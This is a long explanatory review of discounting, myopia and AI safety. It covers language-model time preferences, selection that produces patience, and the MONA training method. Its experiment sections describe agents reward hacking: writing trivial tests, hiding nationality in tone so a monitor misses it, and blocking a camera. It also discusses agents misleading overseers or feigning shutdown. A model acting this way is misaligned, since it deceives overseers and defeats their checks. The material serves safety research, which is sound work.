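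γ still affects real agents because common algorithms choose whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. At γ = 0.5 the later reward is worth less than 0.13, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth more than 1.9. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an agent with γ below about 0.80 settles into the worse of two loops.

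With discounting, an agent may even fail to reach its goal. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, the goal is five moves away, and the moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Staying near the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the agent should go to the goal, for a total cost of 15. If the discount factor γ is below about 0.916, staying near the start has a lower discounted cost than going to the goal.

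Raising γ towards 1 eventually gives the policy with the highest average reward, but Naik and colleagues argue that learning becomes unstable and that the γ required depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Their argument applies only to continuing tasks. When a task has an end, the total reward per episode already provides a clear objective, though they call tasks with very long episodes "episodic in name only".

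The agents in these examples won't give up reward now for a larger reward later, and a designer who wants a safe agent uses discounting to get exactly that behavior. But the designer then has to treat impatience as part of the agent's goal and accept a lower average reward. If γ is only a training setting, engineers will raise it whenever a higher value improves results and their algorithms can handle it, as OpenAI did.

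## Does training with a high discount rate produce an agent that is impatient and stays so?

Even if engineers keep γ low throughout training, the finished system may not discount at that rate. The training algorithm uses γ to score actions and then makes high-scoring ones more likely. This produces a network that behaves in ways that scored well, whatever its reasons for behaving that way. (The link is closest in systems like DQN, whose network estimates the discounted sum itself and picks the action with the highest estimate.)

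*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which only immediate reward counts, from myopic cognition, in which the trained system cares only about the present. It warns that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition.

### Goals that reach past the episode

Suppose every training episode lasts ten steps and γ is 0.9. One possible agent discounts by 0.9 per step forever. Another does the same for the first ten steps, but gives every later reward the same weight as one ten steps away, which is 0.35. The two agents make identical choices in every training episode, so we can't distinguish them by their training scores. In a longer task, the first agent gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The second still gives it 0.35, so it would give up 1 unit of reward now for 3 units 1,000 steps later.

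This is the same problem as the moved coin in CoinRun, except that the length of delays changes after training instead of the coin's position. An engineer could lengthen the episodes, but some delays will always be longer than any the agent encountered in training.

A myopic goal can also lead to far-sighted behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent that only wants to imitate a human at each moment. If it sees someone buy paperclips and wrongly infers that people want as many as possible, it may start turning everything into paperclips. The post adds that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so a myopic agent is not guaranteed to be safe.

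Language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people who save, invest and plan careers. A model that imitates a careful investor may accumulate resources even if it has no preference about when rewards arrive. Any discounting is applied later during reinforcement learning, and most developers don't use it.

If designers did know a system's goal, they could prove more about its behaviour. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study agents that follow nearly optimal policies and soon shut down. They prove that such agents will still shut down almost as soon after a small enough change to their environment, provided they don't "play dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but allows escape. They mention a high discount rate as one reason a goal might encourage shutdown, even if it doesn't reflect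 human values. But applying the proof requires knowing the agent's actual goal, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover an agent that learned a different goal from the one used in training.

### Measuring the patience of language models

Researchers can also estimate a trained model's time preferences from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount a model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, the model gives money after that delay half the weight of money now. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights.

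GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model scale while the exponential fit got worse, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't establish this, because the curve, 1/(1 + kt), can be steep or shallow depending on k. Money five years away keeps 14% of its weight at k = 0.1 per month, but less than 2% at k = 1 per month.

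In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated k with a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later.

| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves the weight (days) | Weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 | 0.63 |
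| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 | 0.40 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 | 0.17 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 | 0.10 |

*Values of k from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who took the human figures from earlier research. The last two columns follow from k.*

By this measure, the models are several times more patient than people. But *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that an earlier set of models all discounted more steeply than people. It used different questions, with delays of up to 50 years, so the two results don't show that models have become more patient.

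Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the two Qwen3 models more closely, changing the later sum until a model switched its answer. The models' apparent patience largely disappeared. Qwen3-4B's median k rose to 0.018, above the human figure, with a maximum of 0.66. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing inflation among its reasons. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, on the grounds that the delay might help with impulse control.

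These answers don't fit any single discount rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount factor from conditions on an agent's preferences. Qwen3-8B violated one of these conditions, that the agent prefers a reward sooner to the same reward later. A model should choose the later reward more often as the premium for waiting grows and less often as the delay grows, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow this pattern.

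Prompts can also change the result. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when prompted to think about the future.

Stronger models handle time more coherently. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. On these, the small Qwen3 model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on which option was listed first. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. This shows that they can reason about a deadline, but not how much weight they give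 to what happens after it.

None of these studies compares models trained with different values of γ, so they can't show how far a training discount carries over into a model's preferences. They suggest that a safety designer should check the shape of those preferences as well as their strength. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically at the human rate of 0.013 per day, and its resources double every year. Waiting one year is worth 0.35 times as much as spending now, so the agent looks impatient. But waiting ten years is worth 21 times as much as spending now, because the discount factor, 1/(1 + kt), falls more slowly than the resources grow. For any discount rate k, a long enough wait is worth more than spending now.

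### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it acts during a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. The ranking predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best.

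A model motivated by its ranking of outcomes should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is close to chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better, but the promised outcomes did not motivate them to do so.

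*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. In one condition, models expressed more concern for others and the environment when asked about their preferences than their choices in the games suggested. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence against such a gap. When they asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

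Neither Zhou and Ackerman's experiment nor the open-ended questions concerned delay. A more direct test of impatience would let an agent give up progress on its current task to gain computing power or access that would help only later. Until a model has passed such tests, its steep discounting of hypothetical dollars is weak evidence that it would forgo real resources.

Researchers can also alter a model's time preferences without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the parts of a small Qwen3 model involved in choosing between short-term and long-term options, then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it ran. The strongest useful setting multiplied the likelihood of long-term completions relative to short-term ones by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern shifted the model toward short-term ones. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation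 Addition* (2026) applied the same technique to advice on whether to take money now or later. A designer might use this technique to make a model more impatient, but anyone with access to the model's internal activity could use it to make the model patient again.

### When selection rewards patience

Training can favour far-sighted behaviour even when γ is 0, if another process selects among the learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

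| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

*Reward at the current step.*

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that discounts exponentially should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. Learners with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, as their designers intended.

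Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms:

1. Several learners train in parallel, each with γ = 0.
2. After a set number of steps, the outer loop compares their latest rewards.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. It randomly adjusts the learners' settings, and training resumes.

With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although γ and the rewards had not changed. Shorter intervals between comparisons made cooperation more common.

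Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that a learner that cooperates gets better results over several steps than one that defects, so the outer loop copies it. But cooperation spread even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. The second explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which tends to make its current reward higher, so the outer loop favors it even though γ = 0 was supposed to discourage cooperation.

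The second mechanism doesn't need an outer loop. In another experiment, a single learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a version of this that arises from the agent's reasoning. In its example, an agent gains 1 by pressing a button but loses 10 if its predecessor pressed it. An agent that believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does expects −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. It may therefore refrain for the sake of its own current reward, without caring about its successor.

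As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to near its original level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests and drove some types of reader away.

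One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* cites the experiment as a reason to think that producing myopic agents by rewarding short-sighted behaviour will be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. This commenter would prefer that designers shape how a model reasons. Another is more optimistic about current methods, which mostly reinforce individual actions instead of selecting whole policies, and expects them to teach agents to defect in cases like the experiment's if training includes similar ones.

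Developers also select whole systems, though less formally, when they compare training runs and release the model that performs best. If they judge models on long tasks, they may select for patience, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did. But developers make far fewer comparisons than that outer loop, so the effect could be much weaker.

### Plans that last and plans that don't

Even an agent that starts out impatient may have reason to change. Whether it does depends largely on whether it is time-consistent, meaning that it carries out its earlier plans unless it learns something new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as it ages. If it initially counts a reward at step 50 as twice as important as one at step 60, it must still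 do so at step 49. Strotz's result about exponential discounting follows from theirs.

A hyperbolic discounter breaks this condition. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when the time comes. An agent with k = 0.25 per day would do the same:

| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later | Choice |
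|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $11.76 | $12.57 | $110 |
| 6 | $40.00 | $40.00 | Either |
| 0 | $100.00 | $88.00 | $100 |

On the first day, the agent can foresee that it will change its mind, so it would pay up to 81 cents immediately to bind itself to the $110. An exponential discounter has no reason to pay, because its preference doesn't change over time. It always prefers the $110 if γ is above 0.91 per day, and the $100 if γ is below that.

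If the hyperbolic agent can rewrite its own preferences, it has reason to make its later self more patient. The weight it gives a reward t days away falls at a proportional rate of k/(1 + kt), which is 25% per day for rewards due now but only 2.9% for rewards 30 days away. It therefore wants its self in 30 days to discount at 2.9% per day, and its self in a year at 0.3%. This is worrying if larger models do tend towards hyperbolic discounting, as Mazeika and colleagues found, because a capable model that acted on such preferences could begin very impatient and deliberately become patient.

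A planning window of fixed length is inconsistent too. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward at any time, with the reward growing as it waits. It could take 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It faces the same kind of choice at every step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait twice and then take 3/4. A fixed deadline is consistent because, unlike the window, it doesn't move forward as time passes.

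However, a consistent agent doesn't necessarily stay impatient. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses power discounting, which weights a reward by t^(−β), where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives and β is greater than 1. The agent never revises its plans, but its effective horizon grows as it ages. With β = 2, the horizon is about 10 steps at age 10 and about 1,000 steps at age 1,000. A designer who wants lasting impatience specifically needs exponential discounting.

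### Would an impatient agent make itself patient?

Writers on LessWrong disagree about whether impatience would survive in a capable agent. Some argue that an exponential discounter has no motive to become patient, because its discount rate is part of what it wants. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units in ten steps. It values the later reward at 0.70, so it takes the 1. If it rewrote itself to have γ = 0.99, it would wait for the 2. By its present standards that is a loss of 0.30, so it should refuse the rewrite.

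Others reply that long-term thinking is convergent, meaning that capable minds tend to develop it whatever their goals. Even a short-sighted agent has to understand that a rock will still exist tomorrow, and the skills it needs to model and influence the world work over long periods as well as short ones. They expect most systems that can think about the distant future to care about it too, or to contain parts that do, and they consider an impatient, highly capable agent possible but very unnatural. The first side answers that an agent can understand the future without caring about it, and points out that plenty of clever people are short-sighted.

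The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The first argument is sound for an agent that discounts exponentially, understands its own preferences and controls its own modifications. It doesn't address whether training would produce such an agent, which the second side disputes. Krueger and colleagues' results lend the second side some support, since selection produced far-sighted behaviour in learners designed to be myopic. But those learners were tiny programs that played a simple game and did no long-term thinking.

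The first argument is also weaker than it seems, because an impatient agent has a reason not to become patient today but hardly any reason to stay impatient later. If the rewrite in the example took effect in 100 steps, just before the same choice, the loss of 0.30 would have a present value of about 0.000008. The agent would accept the rewrite in exchange for an immediate reward of 0.00001, which a patient company or another AI might gladly offer. Likewise, an impatient agent that helps build its successor has little reason to care whether the successor is patient if the successor starts work after the agent's horizon has passed.

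### Where the resources end up

Impatient agents may also lose ground to patient ones without any agent changing its preferences. Mitra and Sorger's version of Ramsey's conjecture, in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital, would give patient AI systems the same advantage. The Keynes–Ramsey rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose two agents live off their investments, earn the same return g and have η = 1. Their resources then grow at g minus their own discount rates, so the ratio between them changes at

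ρ(impatient) − ρ(patient),

whatever the return is. If the discount rates are 1 and 0.05 per year, the patient agent's holdings grow 2.6 times as large relative to the other's every year. If it starts with 1% of their combined resources, it has half after about five years and 99% after about ten.

This depends on the conditions of Mitra and Sorger's proof, and also on both agents earning the same return and being able to keep and reinvest what they earn. If the impatient agent earned an extra 0.95 per year, perhaps through quick seizures that the patient one avoided, it would keep its share. An AI system that hands its profits to its owner each month can't build up a fortune this way, however patient it is.

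In that case, the owners would do the selecting. A company that wants an agent for year-long projects will tend to choose one that performs well over a year, and competitors that insist on impatient agents may lose business. A developer that builds impatient agents would therefore limit what those agents accumulate, but would also leave more of the market to patient agents built by others.

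## How much performance is lost, and can outside judgement restore it?

The amount of business a developer would lose by building impatient agents depends on how much worse those agents perform. Many long tasks give a reward only at the end, and a low discount factor γ gives that reward very little weight in the agent's first choices.

| Discount factor γ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
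|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

*Weight of a reward, by how far away it is.*

A high discount rate hurts performance when a smaller, earlier reward competes with a larger, later one, which is why Thornley expects less patient agents to be less useful. If an agent's only possible reward is 1,000 steps away, the agent should still pursue it, because even a reward with a tiny weight is better than none.

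### The most that impatience can cost

Suppose people judge an agent's results with a discount factor γₑ, but the agent plans with a lower one, γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a bound on the resulting loss. If the agent knows exactly how its environment works, and every reward lies between 0 and R, it loses at most

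R(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)).

This equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γₑ) and 1/(1−γ). The bound follows in three steps:

1. Judging a policy with γₑ instead of γ gives its later rewards more weight. This can't lower the policy's value, and it raises the value by at most R times the difference in horizons.
2. The agent's policy is the best one at γ. At γ, it is therefore worth at least as much as the policy that is best at γₑ.
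3. When people judge both policies with γₑ, the agent's policy can fall behind by no more than the largest increase in step 1.

With γₑ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most 100R. It loses at most 50R if it plans with γ = 0.98, 90R with γ = 0.9 and 98R with γ = 0.5.

Some tasks come close to this limit. Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing for seven steps and then a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. Evaluated at γₑ = 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so the agent's choice loses 93% of the available value.

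Most tasks are more forgiving. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a task that limit the loss. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of the resulting bounds, which in slightly simplified notation is

aκ(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1−a))).

Here κ is the largest difference in discounted value between any two states when the agent follows its best policy, and a measures how much the agent's actions can change what happens next, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely, in at least one state). If a is 1 and κ is as large as possible, this bound equals the earlier one. But if the agent can recover from any bad position while losing only R in discounted value, the bound at γ = 0.9 falls from 90R to 9R.

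If a is 0, impatience doesn't reduce performance. Lefebvre and Durand's example is a recommender system whose suggestions don't affect later ones, which an engineer can safely run with γ = 0. However, an agent that can't influence what happens next can't accumulate resources either, so impatience doesn't make it any safer. Where accumulation matters, having many resources is worth much more than having few, so κ is large and the bound allows a large loss.

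In any finite problem, the best policy stops changing once γ passes a certain level, called the Blackwell discount factor. If γ is above that level, an engineer can lower it to that level without reducing the agent's performance, but the agent will still accumulate resources if doing so is part of the best policy.

### When a short horizon improves results

These bounds assume that the agent knows how its environment works. Real agents have to learn this from limited data, and Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show that a lower γ can then give better results, even when people judge the results with a high one. With H for the effective horizon at γ and Hₑ for the horizon at γₑ, their full bound on the loss is

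R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed the result of each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that would be best at γ under at least one way the environment might work. The bound holds with probability 1−δ. A longer horizon makes the first term smaller and the second larger.

The second term covers overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data instead of real patterns. A planner picks the policy that looks best in its learned model of the environment. With a high γ, it has more policies to choose from and errors in the model affect its forecasts over more steps, so it is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong. At γ = 0 only one policy can be best, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward. With 10 states and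 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them could be best as γ approaches 1.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with γₑ = 0.99. They gave the planner 5 to 50 short records of an agent acting at random. The best γ for planning could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise as the planner got more data.

The formula shows how quickly this benefit fades. If Π stays fixed, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data doubles the horizon. But the bound is too loose for choosing γ. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, a horizon of 100 steps minimises it only after about a million observations of each action in each state (with δ = 0.05). Better prior knowledge has the same effect as more data, as *POMRL* (2022) found by giving a planner more accurate information about its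 environment in advance.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit in agents that learn values directly from experience. They prove that for a standard learning method, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. The penalty is

((γₑ − γ)/2γ) × (estimated value)².

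With γₑ = 0.99, the penalty's multiplier is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty keeps a few lucky observations from making estimates far too optimistic.

In simulated robot tasks, Amit and colleagues limited the agent's experience to 200,000 steps or fewer and measured its total reward without discounting. With the full 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99, and with fewer steps, lower values generally did better. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states much more thoroughly than others, or when the agent moved quickly through the whole range of states. In small grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well as a lower γ, so an engineer who only wants to prevent overfitting doesn't need to lower γ.

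Lefebvre and Durand provide more recent support by extending the analysis to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as most practical systems do. They conclude that a short horizon may be especially useful for these agents. Such an agent has less control over what happens next, so it gains less from planning far ahead.

This benefit of a low γ depends on the agent's ignorance, so it shrinks as the agent learns more, as does the apparent discounting that Gabaix and Laibson described. This is a problem for a safety designer because a developer might use a low γ for a weak agent and then have good commercial reasons to raise it as the agent improves.

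### How long are the tasks?

By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying headphones online takes eight actions, while debugging a large program or analysing a dataset can take dozens or hundreds.

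At γ = 0.9, a reward eight steps away keeps 43% of its weight, and one 200 steps away keeps less than a billionth. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 92% and 13%. Similarly, when rewards are discounted by calendar time, a rate high enough to deter the one-day break-in described earlier also discourages tasks that take a week.

Wang, Bai and their co-authors collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents that worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. Small risks of error also compound, so an agent with a 1% chance of ruining its task at each step will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this study, so current agents can probably handle longer tasks than its results suggest.

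*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it chooses each action by how good that step looks on its own. For example, suppose the agent scores action A higher than action B, but A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads to a reward of M. The agent takes A and misses the reward, however large M is.

Considering more options at once doesn't solve the problem. Beam search, a common method, keeps a fixed number of promising partial plans and drops the rest. If the environment contains enough dead ends that look better than B, the search drops B at the first step. But the paper also proves that in some environments, looking just one step ahead raises the reward from zero to the best possible.

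These proofs apply directly to a myopic agent, which ignores M. An agent with γ above zero will choose B if M is large enough, so its loss has a limit, but the limit can be enormous when the reward is far away.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also reports experiments in which language models answered questions by following links through a large graph of facts. Each comparison kept the model fixed and changed only the method of choosing links. Some first links were traps, which looked best immediately but led away from the answer.

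| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates possible futures, three steps deep by default, uses them to re-evaluate the first step, and replans after every action. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. On a set of simulated household tasks, FLARE raised an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE.

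The figures from these experiments show how much performance an agent can lose by ignoring what comes next, whatever its reason. They also suggest that a fairly short horizon can recover much of the loss, at least when the answer is only a few links away. But these agents lacked foresight rather than patience, so the figures don't measure the performance lost to a discount rate.

### An overseer who supplies the foresight

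An impatient agent loses a lot by ignoring the future, but a designer could have someone else consider the future on its behalf. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks with several steps, where an early step is worth little by itself but prepares for a later one. Such a hack is an investment, and an agent has a reason to make it only if the later reward counts when it takes the early step.

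MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent with γ = 0 but adds a second reward, so that in state s the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The immediate reward is r. The approval, A, is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a whole task, just as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.
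2. The overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without using the outcome.
3. The training algorithm cuts the attempt into single steps and treats each one as a separate episode.
4. It makes an action more likely if that action's own reward and approval were high, and ignores everything that happened afterwards.

Suppose buying a piece of software lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit now and raises it by a total of 5 units over the next hundred steps. With γ = 0 and no overseer, the agent would not buy it. If the overseer foresees the gain and gives an approval of 5, the agent buys it. Now suppose a second purchase has the same effect on reward, but works by giving the agent control of its owner's accounts. The overseer can refuse to approve that one, whereas with a discount rate alone the agent would make both purchases or neither.

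Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, so code that returned the list unchanged would pass. The MONA agent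 wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised each loan application, was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the model could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

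The ordinary agent scored higher than that. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its score.

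The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4-by-4 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the original researchers' published data.

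| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack. Another experiment, an auction between two agents, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

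In all three successful experiments, MONA earned less measured reward because it gave up the hack, so it did as well as or better than ordinary training at what the designers wanted. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had chosen them because they contained a tempting hack. In a task where the best long plan is also harmless, giving up measured reward would mean doing worse at what the designers wanted. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would gather money, computing power or influence.

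Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the Camera Dropbox agent could plan. With a very short horizon and poor approval, it failed to push in any box. With a longer horizon, it did what the designers wanted, and with an even longer one, it blocked the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it started doing so. This is direct evidence that a limited horizon can allow a useful plan and rule out a harmful one, provided the harmful plan takes longer. However, the researchers point out that a designer usually won't know how long the shortest harmful plan is.

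A longer horizon does not always improve performance. In one example, an agent that considers only the next step happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses a path that begins well but ends at −91.

### What the overseer has to foresee

The amount of lost performance that MONA restores depends on the approval, A. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A is exactly the future reward that the best policy would earn after each action, the myopic agent behaves optimally. If A is instead the future reward that a human expert would earn by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at every step it picks the best available action by the expert's forecast, which may not be the action the expert would have picked.

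However, MONA gives the agent no reason to learn a plan whose value the overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still mostly detect and correct their reward hacks. They intend it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

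The forecasts don't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. But even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

Using what actually happens after each action to improve the forecasts can bring the hacks back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a second, unchanging model made from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to use nationality. In the extreme case, where the overseer watches the whole task and passes the final reward back to each action, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action is without seeing what the agent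 does next.

Approval can also bring resource accumulation back. The proof that ideal approval makes a myopic agent optimal applies to any long-term objective, including those best served by hoarding. If an overseer believes that more servers will help the company in five years and approves of buying them, an agent with γ = 0 will buy them, even though it gives no weight to future rewards. This helps if the overseer understands why the servers are useful and would notice if the agent were collecting too many. But an overseer who judges each purchase separately might approve a hundred reasonable ones that together give the agent a dangerous amount of power.

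The agent may also try to mislead the overseer. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a persuasive but false justification for an action. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test. A designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious harm on its own. A language model that writes and runs thousands of lines of code in one step could seize resources entirely within that step.

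Like γ, MONA affects what training rewards but doesn't guarantee which goals the agent ends up with. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add.

### Can a model replace the overseer?

Judging every action takes a lot of work. The original Camera Dropbox runs took about a million training steps with a neural network. If a person spent ten seconds judging each step, a single run would take them about 2,800 hours, so developers would have to rely mostly on models for approval.

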